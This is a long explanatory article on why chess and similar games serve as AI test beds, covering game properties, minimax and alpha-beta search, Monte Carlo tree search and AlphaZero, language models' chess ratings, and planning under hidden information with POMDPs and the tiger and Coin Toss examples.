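# Chess-style games as test beds for AI, and how they differ from the open world

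## What makes chess a fully specified game

Chess, Go and similar board games have served as test beds for artificial intelligence since the field began. A chess-style game has a fully visible position, complete known rules, a finite set of moves and an unambiguous result. Programs passed the best human players at chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and at Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. People mostly want to use AI outside games, on roads, in hospitals and on office computers. How far a result in chess applies there depends on which features of chess made it possible.

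### Why researchers chose chess

Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives four reasons for starting with this game. The permitted moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, people generally believe that skilful play requires thinking, and the game's discrete structure suits a digital machine. Shannon conceded that chess itself might have no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help solve problems such as telephone routing and translation.

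The belief that chess requires thinking mattered a good deal. Ensmenger's history *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) describes the game's long reputation as the summit of human intellect. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued in 1973 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity.

The "drosophila" of that title is the fruit fly, and the comparison goes back to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify spending a physics institute's expensive computer time on chess. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965, while John McCarthy, another founder of the field, remembered it as probably 1966. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) explained the comparison by imagining someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants because they are more useful.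 Morgan could have answered that fruit flies breed a generation in two weeks, live by the thousand in a bottle and cost little to feed. Chess has similar advantages for AI research because games are quick, plentiful and cheap.

Chess-style games are also easy to score. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), the text of a panel at that year's main international AI conference, gives accurate measurement as one of the main arguments for using chess. Tournament players have numerical ratings based on their results, so researchers can place a program on the same scale as people. They can also compare it with human players by drawing on centuries of expertise and detailed psychological studies. One panellist, Tony Marsland, described twenty years of computer championships as a long series of experiments that had identified which methods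 worked. Another, David Wilkins, observed that in natural language research it could be hard to tell whether the latest thesis improved on earlier work. Chess ratings are still in use. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Kaggle rank general-purpose language models by their chess results.

Using chess as a test bed had drawbacks, which people in the field pointed out early. On the 1991 panel, Jonathan Schaeffer said that this research had turned into research on computer chess, where speeding up a move generator by ten per cent counted as progress. McCarthy thought that sportsmen and businessmen had taken over the subject. Ensmenger argues that chess led AI researchers to favour deep search over other approaches, much as work with fruit flies led geneticists to study inheritance and neglect embryology. This is a fair account of the 1970s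 and 1980s, though Ensmenger wrote it before programs that learn by self-play had changed what board games could contribute.

Wilkins also listed real-world problems that researchers can ignore in chess, including noise, the need to respond in real time, actions that fail, and phenomena nobody has encountered before. Chess avoids these problems through different features.

### Agents, states and rewards

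The standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) defines an agent as anything that perceives an environment and acts in it. The state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. An observation is what the agent receives from the environment, which may be less than the state. An action is something the agent can do, and a reward is a number that scores how things are going. For a chess program, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward is usually 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. A language model working as an agent needs software, called the harness, to feed it observations, keep its memory and carry out its actions.

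Researchers combine these pieces in a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). "Markov" means that once the current state is known, the past adds nothing to the prediction. The agent's task is to choose actions that maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A two-player game fits the model if the opponent's way of playing is fixed, because the opponent's replies then count as part of the environment. In the partially observable version, the agent receives only observations that depend on the state, and has to act on the history of what it has seen and done. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this version as its general definition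 of an environment.

The state of a chess game includes more than the positions of the pieces. Under the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), a player loses the right to castle, a joint move of king and rook, once the king has moved, and loses the right to castle with a particular rook once that rook has moved. If the king moves and later returns to its original square, the board looks the same as if the king had never moved, but the player can no longer castle. The *en passant* rule also depends on the previous move. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn can capture it as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move.

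Shannon defined a position by five items: where the pieces stand, whose move it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. The count is needed because fifty moves without a capture or pawn move allow a draw. Shannon left out, "for simplicity", the rule that a position occurring three times also allows a draw. Including that rule would require storing the positions since the last capture or pawn move, because earlier positions cannot recur.

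### The properties one at a time

Three of the properties of chess concern what the players know. *Perfect information* means every player knows, at each of their moves, everything that has happened in the game so far. *Complete information* means every player knows the rules, the possible moves and everyone's payoffs. *Full observability* means an agent's current observation determines the whole state, so the agent doesn't need to infer or remember anything. Under *partial observability*, several states remain possible. Two people who have followed a whole game have perfect information about it, but a program that receives only a picture of their board is in a partially observable environment, because the picture doesn't show who may still castle.

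Chess involves no chance, apart from deciding who plays White. The number of possible moves is finite, about 30 in a typical position by Shannon's estimate. The moves are also discrete, meaning that they are separate options, unlike the continuous range of positions of a steering wheel. The players take turns, and the board does not change while they think. Russell and Norvig call such an environment static. They class chess with a clock as "semidynamic", because the position stays the same but delay counts against the player.

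Chess has a fixed win condition, checkmate, which is separable from the rules of movement. The same board and pieces could be used for a game in which each player tries to get checkmated. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in general terms, defining the environment as the states, actions and transitions, and the task as the reward, starting point and stopping point.

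Chess is also a *closed environment*, one whose states, actions and rules a designer has fixed in advance, whether or not the agent knows them. This is truer of chess on a computer than of chess in a tournament hall. FIDE admits in the preface to its Laws that they cannot cover every situation, and relies on arbiters' judgement for the rest. People knock pieces over, clocks are faulty, and players make illegal moves, for which the ordinary penalty is two extra minutes for the opponent the first time and loss of the game the second. A chess program needs no such penalty if its software accepts only legal moves, so the game is closed partly because programmers make it so.

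Last, chess can be run in a *simulator*, a program that computes exactly what follows from any action. The simulator takes little compute and can be restarted at will. Russell and Norvig show that it needs only a starting state and a function that updates it. A learning system can lose a million practice games without harming anyone. Li and colleagues contrast this with real settings, such as practising driving on public roads, where nobody can reproduce the same situation twice and failures are expensive.

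Because chess has perfect information, no chance and a guaranteed end, every position is either a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. In principle, one could find out which by drawing the *game tree* (the branching diagram of all the ways the game can continue), marking the result at the tip of each branch and working backwards. In practice, this would take far too long. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ continuations from the opening position, so a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

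### Pairs that are easy to confuse

Published work often swaps the terms "imperfect information" and "incomplete information". Luo and colleagues, for instance, gloss partial observability as "incomplete information", which in game theory means something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates uncertainty about the structure of a game (who is playing, what they can do, what they stand to gain) from uncertainty about which moves have occurred. Poker has complete information because everyone knows the deck, the betting rules and the ranking of hands, and everyone wants the chips. Its information is imperfect because nobody sees the other players' cards. A sealed-bid auction can have incomplete information, because the bidders may not know what the item is worth to their rivals.

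Backgammon is fully observable but involves chance. Both players see every piece and every roll of the dice, and neither can predict the next roll. (Some authors reserve "perfect information" for games without chance, but under the definition above backgammon has it.) Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, involves no chance but hides part of the position. Whether something counts as hidden or as chance can also depend on what the agent knows. Russell and Norvig note that poker becomes deterministic for a player who can track the order of the deck.

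Chess players can see the whole board but not what their opponent intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategic uncertainty, and it remains even when information is both perfect and complete. A lecture table in the National University of Singapore's *Environment types* accordingly marks chess as "strategic" where it marks other environments as deterministic or not. A player with a forced win can ignore this uncertainty because the win works against any reply. But in most positions nobody knows whether a forced win exists, so a guess about the opponent is useful.

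Knowing the rules is also different from seeing the full state of the game. A solitaire player knows all the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, while someone playing a new video game may see the entire map without knowing what the buttons do. Both examples come from a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, as summarised in Alex's Notes.

### Eight environments compared

Russell and Norvig scored ten environments, from chess to the control of a refinery, on five properties. Taxi driving lacked all five. The table below scores the longer list in the same way. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time on a map they can only partly see. The game with undisclosed rules is turn-based and shows everything relevant on the screen. The last row covers a language model with access to a firm's files, email and command line.

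| Environment | Perfect information | Complete information | Full observability | No chance | Finite, discrete moves | Turns | Fixed win condition | Closed | Cheap restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
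| Fog of War chess | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft II | No | Yes | No | Almost | Finite but vast | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, at more cost |
| Game with undisclosed rules | Yes | No | Yes | Varies | Yes | Yes | Yes, but undisclosed | Yes | Usually |
| Driving | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| AI agent on a company's computers | No | No | No | No | Discrete, but impossible to list by effect | No | Rarely | No | Partly |

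Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Driving has a destination, but a good journey is also safe, lawful and reasonably comfortable, and no rule book fixes how much of one to trade for another. Driving simulators are useful but only approximate the road. A company's computer administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot recall an email that a customer has read. The agent's commands are strings of ordinary characters, so in that sense they are as discrete as chess moves, but their effects may not be, once other programs and people respond to them.

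The distinction between games and the real world therefore covers several differences, and two recent statements from Google DeepMind emphasize different ones. Kelly contrasts chess with a world that lacks perfect information, which is a reason to add poker to a set of tests, since its players can't see every card. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) stresses that the world has no scores or rule books, both of which poker has. Some games are also less fully specified than chess. Moufarek and Bolton plan to study agents in EVE Frontier, an online game whose rules can change during play.

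Researchers can study the differences between chess and the open world separately by changing one feature of the game at a time. Fog of War chess hides much of the board but keeps the turns and pieces and adds no dice, so when a strong chess program plays it badly, hidden information is the first cause to check.

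## How search and self-play use a visible board and known rules

Chess has a definite value under best play, but the game is too big to find that value by following every line to the end. Programs instead examine a small part of the game tree and estimate the rest. Their methods depend on particular features of the game.

### Working backwards from the end

Backward induction starts with positions where the game is over and the rules give the result, then moves to positions one move from the end. If the player to move can reach a position they have won, the current position is a win for that player. If every move leads to a win for the opponent, it is a loss, and otherwise it is a draw. The same reasoning settles positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the start. The method needs a game that must end, a finite list of moves and a result nobody disputes. It also needs a visible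 position, because a player who can't tell two positions apart can't choose a different move in each.

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the result for chess in 1913, though by a different argument. The result proves that a value exists but does not show what it is. Shannon illustrated this with a version of chess in which players may pass. In that version, one can prove that White can always get at least a draw, but the proof does not identify a good move. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position that has no winning move.

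Researchers have worked out how some smaller games end with best play. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists checkers as a draw and Connect Four as a win for the first player. For chess, programmers have computed exact tables for endings with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

When a program can't search to the end of the game, it can look a few moves ahead, score the resulting positions, and work backwards from those scores. In the example below, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Positive scores are good for White. The individual scores are invented, but the three results in the last column come from a diagram by Shannon.

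| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Result if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +8, +2 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +5 | −6 |

Black chooses the lowest score in each row, so White chooses the row whose lowest score is highest. White therefore plays A, even though B could lead to the best position, because Black would never allow that position. This method, called *minimax*, relies on chess being *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, so a single number can represent both players' interests. It also relies on the rules, which determine exactly which replies are possible and what position follows each one.

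Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has finished row A and knows that White can secure +1. In row B, the first reply scores −7. Black can hold White to −7 or worse after B, so the other two replies can't make B better than A and the program skips them. In row C, the first reply scores +3 and settles nothing, but the second scores −6 and the program skips the third. It has looked at six positions instead of nine. (In a deeper tree the program keeps two running limits, called alpha and beta, for the scores that White and Black can already secure.)

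The savings from alpha-beta pruning grow quickly with depth. With 35 moves in each position, a common average for chess, looking six moves ahead (three by each player) leads to 35⁶ final positions, or about 1.8 billion. Knuth and Moore showed in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975) that if the program always tries the best move first, it needs to score only 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 of them, about 21,000 times fewer. With the moves in the worst order, pruning saves nothing, so programmers put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first, and captures are usually a good choice.

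### Why programs need an evaluation function

At best, pruning reduces the work to roughly its square root, which for Shannon's 10¹²⁰ continuations is still 10⁶⁰. Shannon also considered a dictionary giving the right move in every position, but estimated that it would need about 10⁴³ entries. A chess program therefore has to stop searching before the game ends and judge the position it has reached with an *evaluation function*, a formula that turns a position into a number.

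Shannon's sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, such as having no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The program scores both players this way and takes the difference. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, White is 2 points ahead. If White also has one more weak pawn than Black and ten fewer legal moves, the lead shrinks to 2 − 0.5 − 1, or half a point.

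Shannon said that these rules of thumb hold only on average, and that all of them probably have counterexamples. They also fail badly in the middle of an exchange. Just after White captures a queen, White appears to be 9 points ahead, even though Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon's solution was to keep looking ahead until the position is quiet before evaluating it.

Deep Blue followed this plan with far more computing power. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine had 480 purpose-built chips, examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, and had an evaluation function with about 8,000 features. It won the six-game match against Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Its chess knowledge came mostly from people, who chose the features and much of the opening play.

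### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo

This approach didn't work for Go. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, so even perfect pruning at depth six leaves about 31 million positions. Evaluation was the bigger difficulty, because all Go stones are alike, so there are no piece values to add up, and nobody could write a good formula for who was ahead. Plaat (2026) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years.

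*Monte Carlo tree search*, introduced in 2006, replaced the formula with sampling. In its original form, the program plays a position out to the end many times with more or less random moves and counts how often each side wins. This is possible because every game of Go ends and the rules can score any finished board. The method deliberately leaves out most moves. As Plaat points out, this went against what a generation of researchers had learned from minimax, which was to check every move in case a harmless-looking one was dangerous.

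The search builds a tree one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. It adds that position, estimates how good it is, and uses the estimate to update the average score of every move that led to it. Then it starts again. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

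The program needs some way to divide its attention between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. In AlphaGo and its successors it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is the probability a neural network assigned to the move before the search, n is the number of times the program has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. In an example with two moves and c equal to 1, the program has tried move A 90 times, with an average score of 0.10, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.05. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The formula gives A about 0.17 and B about 0.41, so the program tries B next. B's bonus shrinks as its n grows, so if B keeps scoring poorly, the program returns to A.

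AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network: a *policy network*, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, and a *value network*, which estimates who will win from that position. Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained the value network on self-play games. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. According to Plaat, experts had expected such a result to be at least ten years away.

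### AlphaZero's self-play loop

DeepMind then removed human games from the training. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi separately, starting each time from the rules and a network with random settings. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe the training in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. A single network gives both move probabilities *p* and an expected result *v*.

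1. The program plays a game against itself. Before every move it runs a tree search of 800 repetitions, guided by the current network.
2. It records how the search divided its tries among the moves. These proportions, called *π*, also determine which move it plays.
3. At the end, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1, 0 or −1. The program attaches this result to every position in the game, from the point of view of the player to move.
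4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to *π* and *v* moves closer to *z*. The quantity it reduces is (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings.
5. The program plays new games with the improved network.

The loop works because search improves on the network that guides it. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but the search finds a problem with A and tries A 240 times and B 560 times. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards those shares, 0.3 and 0.7. The network's next first guess is closer to the result that took 800 tries, so the next search starts from a better guess and can go further. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes this as distilling the results of search into the network, so that it can reproduce them without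 searching.

AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours on 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match against the 2016 version of Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional engines, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero made up for being a thousand times slower by choosing better which positions to examine.

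According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but a neural network has done all of its evaluation since version 16.1. Leela Chess Zero, a public project, combines self-play with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero did.

Both now play far better than any human. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated the strength of deliberately weakened engines on the rating scale of Lichess, a free chess site where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. Stockfish reached 2838 when limited to examining 3,000 positions per move, which takes an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second. At full strength, it was rated above 3600 in 2025 on CCRL, a list that rates engines by their games against each other. The highest official rating any person has held is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, though the three scales aren't directly comparable.

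### What the game contributes

These methods rely on the fact that, in a perfect-information game, the value of a position depends only on what can happen from there on. It does not depend on what the players would have done in positions that never came up, or on how they reached this one, except for a few details that are part of the state, such as castling rights. A program can therefore analyse any position in isolation and use the result wherever that position occurs. Minimax does this at every branch, and AlphaZero's value network also relies on it. In poker, by contrast, the right bet with a weak hand depends on how the player would bet with a strong one.

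Known rules let software check every move and score every finished game, so AlphaZero could generate as much practice material as its computers had time for, without anyone marking it. (MuZero, which DeepMind built later, learned without being given the rules.) The program labels each position with the game's result, *z*, which correctly records who won but may differ from the position's value under perfect play. If White has a winning position but blunders twenty moves later and loses, the program labels the earlier position as a loss. Millions of games and steadily better players reduce such errors, but they can't guarantee that none remain, particularly in positions that self-play seldom reaches.

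### General language models at chess

General-purpose language models, by contrast, are trained mainly on text. In chess tests, they usually receive the position or the list of moves as text and reply with a written move, which may be illegal. The same kind of network can play well when trained only on chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a Llama model trained on chess. In the same comparison, an older GPT-2 model lost every game against Stockfish's weakest setting because it kept making illegal moves.

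Illegal moves were still deciding games between general-purpose models in 2025. In Kaggle's first chess tournament for these models, held that August, a model lost the game if it failed to give a legal move in four attempts. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost all four of its games this way against OpenAI's o3, which went on to win the tournament.

In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, with Marc Lanctot as last author, published a continuous ranking of 39 models across ten games, from chess and checkers to poker and a word-guessing game. Playing every pair of models equally often would have taken 384,200 games. Their software instead repeatedly estimates the confidence that one model in a pair is stronger and stops scheduling games for that pair once the answer is clear, which cut the total to 147,015. When the team replayed this procedure on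 an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other, it found the same top five with about a quarter of the games.

In chess, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1648 points, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1459 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 1437. The team set the weakest model to zero, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and they can't be compared with human ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon's 189-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash corresponds to an expected score of about 75%. Its expected score against o3, the August 2025 champion, which has 931 points, is 98%.

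To compare models with people, Bhaskar and colleagues had them play 32 games each against eight engines of known strength. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 on the Lichess scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 1822. The median for FIDE Masters, two titles below grandmaster, is 2470. Newer models had surpassed these by the time the study appeared. Gemini 4 Carbon is 333 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro in the November ranking, but that ranking spreads models out more than the Lichess scale does. A rough extrapolation that adjusts for this, using the three models that appear in both, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a Lichess rating of about 2400. That would make it a very strong club player, though it would still lose to a chess engine running on a phone.

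Skill at chess also doesn't guarantee skill at similar games. Gemini 4 Carbon finished last of the 39 models at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw lines on a grid to complete squares. The board is as visible as a chessboard, and the rules are simpler. AlphaZero also had to train separately for each game, but a language model is supposed to be general, so the result is more surprising for Gemini.

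### Keeping track of the position

A chess engine stores the board in memory and updates it exactly after each move. A language model working from text has to track the position as it reasons, and an early error spoils everything that follows. Hu and colleagues tested how well six models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, understood the positions they were given. They took 500 positions without pawns and rotated each by 180 degrees. Only pawns have a fixed direction of movement, so the rotated position is worth the same as the original. Even the most consistent model scored the two versions within the value of three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of cases. The models often wrongly declared the rotated positions illegal. When shown illegal positions, they rejected between 44% and 96% of them.

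Some inconsistency is normal. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stockfish and Leela also scored equivalent positions differently, though other researchers found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. The language models' gaps were far larger. But all six are old by now, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest chess rating of the 39 models in the November ranking, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

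More reasoning helps a good deal. Bhaskar and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, to analyse 15,000 positions. It recommended a legal move without a serious error in 8,602 (57%). On a high setting, its first move avoided a serious error in 87% of ordinary positions and 82% of tactical puzzles. These results are not directly comparable with the first, because the positions were different and a deeper engine search judged the moves.

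The same team also built a small language model, QUEEN, with direct access to the internal representations of Leela's network. They first trained it on questions about where pieces stand and what they can do, including after up to eight moves. Then they ran a version of AlphaZero's loop that used written analysis. QUEEN analysed the positions after three candidate moves, another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and Stockfish helped filter out bad explanations before the next round of training. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster. Early in training, the team tried replacing Leela's network with a written list of the pieces. The share of tactical puzzles in which the model's first move avoided a serious error fell from 74% to 10%, although the list contained the complete position.

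## Hidden information: acting on what might be true

Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search both start from a known position. A robot that can't tell which corridor it is in and a poker player who can't see the other hands don't have one. Each has to choose an action that makes sense across several possible situations. The robot's problem is simpler because nobody is trying to mislead it.

### Belief states

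*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it kept only its best guess, it would lose the information that the other floor was nearly as likely.

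Their model is the partially observable Markov decision process, usually shortened to POMDP. To the ordinary model it adds a set of observations and a function O. O(*o* | *s′*, *a*) is the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. The agent keeps a *belief state* *b*, which gives each state *s* a probability *b*(*s*), and after each action and observation it calculates a new one:

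*b′*(*s′*) = O(*o* | *s′*, *a*) · Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / P(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum over the old states *s* predicts where the action has probably led. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation. Dividing by P(*o* | *a*, *b*), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

A robot in a corridor of four squares illustrates the calculation. The goal is square 3, and the other squares look identical. The robot starts in square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability and tries to move east, which works 90% of the time. Otherwise it moves west. If a wall blocks its move, it stays where it is. After the move but before the robot looks, the chances of its being in squares 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It then sees that it isn't at the goal, which rules out square 3 and scales the remaining probabilities up to 0.1,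 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in square 4 rises to 0.736, so it has learned a good deal about its location without ever seeing the goal.

A correctly calculated belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state, so the agent can forget the rest. In effect, the agent then faces a fully observable problem whose positions are beliefs. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even when the world has only two states.

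### The tiger problem

The best-known small example is the tiger problem, also from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, losing 1 point, and will hear the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time.

At first the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, so opening a door at random is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left a second time, its belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

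| Reports from the left, with none from the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average result of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one report, the agent has a good idea where the tiger is, but it should still not open a door. Acting on the most probable state isn't enough, because the agent also has to consider how unsure it is and how bad a mistake would be.

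Listening doesn't move anything or earn any reward, but it is worth the penalty because it improves a later decision. A chess program has no action like this, since it can already see the whole board. It does spend time thinking, but this only works out what already follows from the board and rules. In a POMDP, the agent gets information by accepting a penalty, which can also be delay or damage. Kaelbling and colleagues don't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions do both, as when a robot drives into a wall and learns that the corridor is a dead end.

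In the long-running version of the problem, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, and later rewards count for somewhat less. The best policy is to listen until one door has two more reports of the tiger than the other, then open the door with fewer reports. The first two reports agree 74.5% of the time. If they disagree, they cancel out and the agent starts over, so on average it listens about 2.7 times before opening a door. After subtracting the penalty for listening, it earns an average of about 4 points per door opened.

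Waiting until one side was three reports ahead would earn more per door, about 5.2 points, but would take longer. Counting each listen and each opened door as one step and ignoring the discount, the two-report rule averages about 1.08 points a step and the three-report rule about 0.98. An agent that could see through the doors would earn 10 points every step, so hiding one fact with two possible values reduces the agent's points per step by nearly nine-tenths, even when it plays perfectly.

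The right amount of listening also depends on how reliable it is. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 85% to 65%, the best policy was to keep listening until one side had five more reports than the other.

### How much harder planning becomes

If the agent can see the state, a plan needs one action for each state at each step, but if it can't, the plan may need a different action for every sequence of observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two possible observations, so a four-step plan has to specify 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 actions, and there are 3¹⁵ such plans, or about 14 million. For ten steps there are about 10⁴⁸⁸. Nearly all of these plans are useless. In the four-step problem, one of five plans is best whatever the agent believes. Good algorithms avoid generating most of the others, but no known method keeps the number of plans small for every problem.

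Complexity theory measures how quickly the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger. When a single agent can see the state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent cannot fully observe the state and has a limited number of steps. It is then as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers expect such problems to need exponential time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a given expected reward. Approximate answers are still possible when later rewards count for less.

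Chess is hard by this measure too. Because the ordinary board has a fixed size, complexity theory has to use a version that can grow. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an *n* × *n* board takes time exponential in *n*. Problems with hidden information are therefore not always harder than chess, and it is fairer to compare problems with the same number of players. For one agent, hiding the state turns a polynomial problem into a PSPACE-complete one. For two players, John Reif showed in 1984 that some games with private information take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

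These statements are about the worst cases as the problems get larger, and people already knew from chess that strong play can be possible even when the worst case is very hard.

### Why an opponent changes the problem

The tiger doesn't care what the agent believes. A poker opponent does, and will bet in ways that make the agent's beliefs wrong.

Game theorists describe what a player can't see with *information sets*. An information set contains all the game situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move, so the player has to act in the same way, or with the same probabilities, in all of them. A belief state adds the probability of each situation. When there is an opponent, those probabilities depend on how the opponent plays as well as on the rules.

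*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to show what follows from this. Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands, but Player 2 does not. Player 1 then chooses to sell the coin or play. On average, selling earns Player 1 $0.50 if the coin is heads and loses $0.50 if it is tails. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2's result is always the opposite of Player 1's.

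When Player 2 guesses, the coin may be heads or tails, and these two situations form one information set. The table shows Player 1's best reply to each of four ways of guessing.

| Player 2's guess | Player 1 with heads | Player 1 with tails | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Sells, +$0.50 | Plays, +$1 | +$0.75 |
| Always tails | Plays, +$1 | Sells, −$0.50 | +$0.25 |
| Half and half | Sells, +$0.50 | Plays, $0 | +$0.25 |
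| Heads 25%, tails 75% | Either, +$0.50 | Either, −$0.50 | $0 |

The last row shows the best Player 2 can do. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability *q*, playing a heads coin earns Player 1 an average of 1 − 2*q*, and playing a tails coin earns 2*q* − 1. At *q* = 0.25 these are +$0.50 and −$0.50, the same as for selling, so Player 1 gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Player 2 can't push Player 1's average below zero, because Player 1 can always average zero by selling every coin.

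Player 2 has to randomise. If Player 2 always makes the same guess, Player 1 can work out which coins to sell, and guessing heads and tails equally often still loses Player 2 an average of 25 cents a game. In chess, by contrast, a player with a winning move can announce it in advance and still win.

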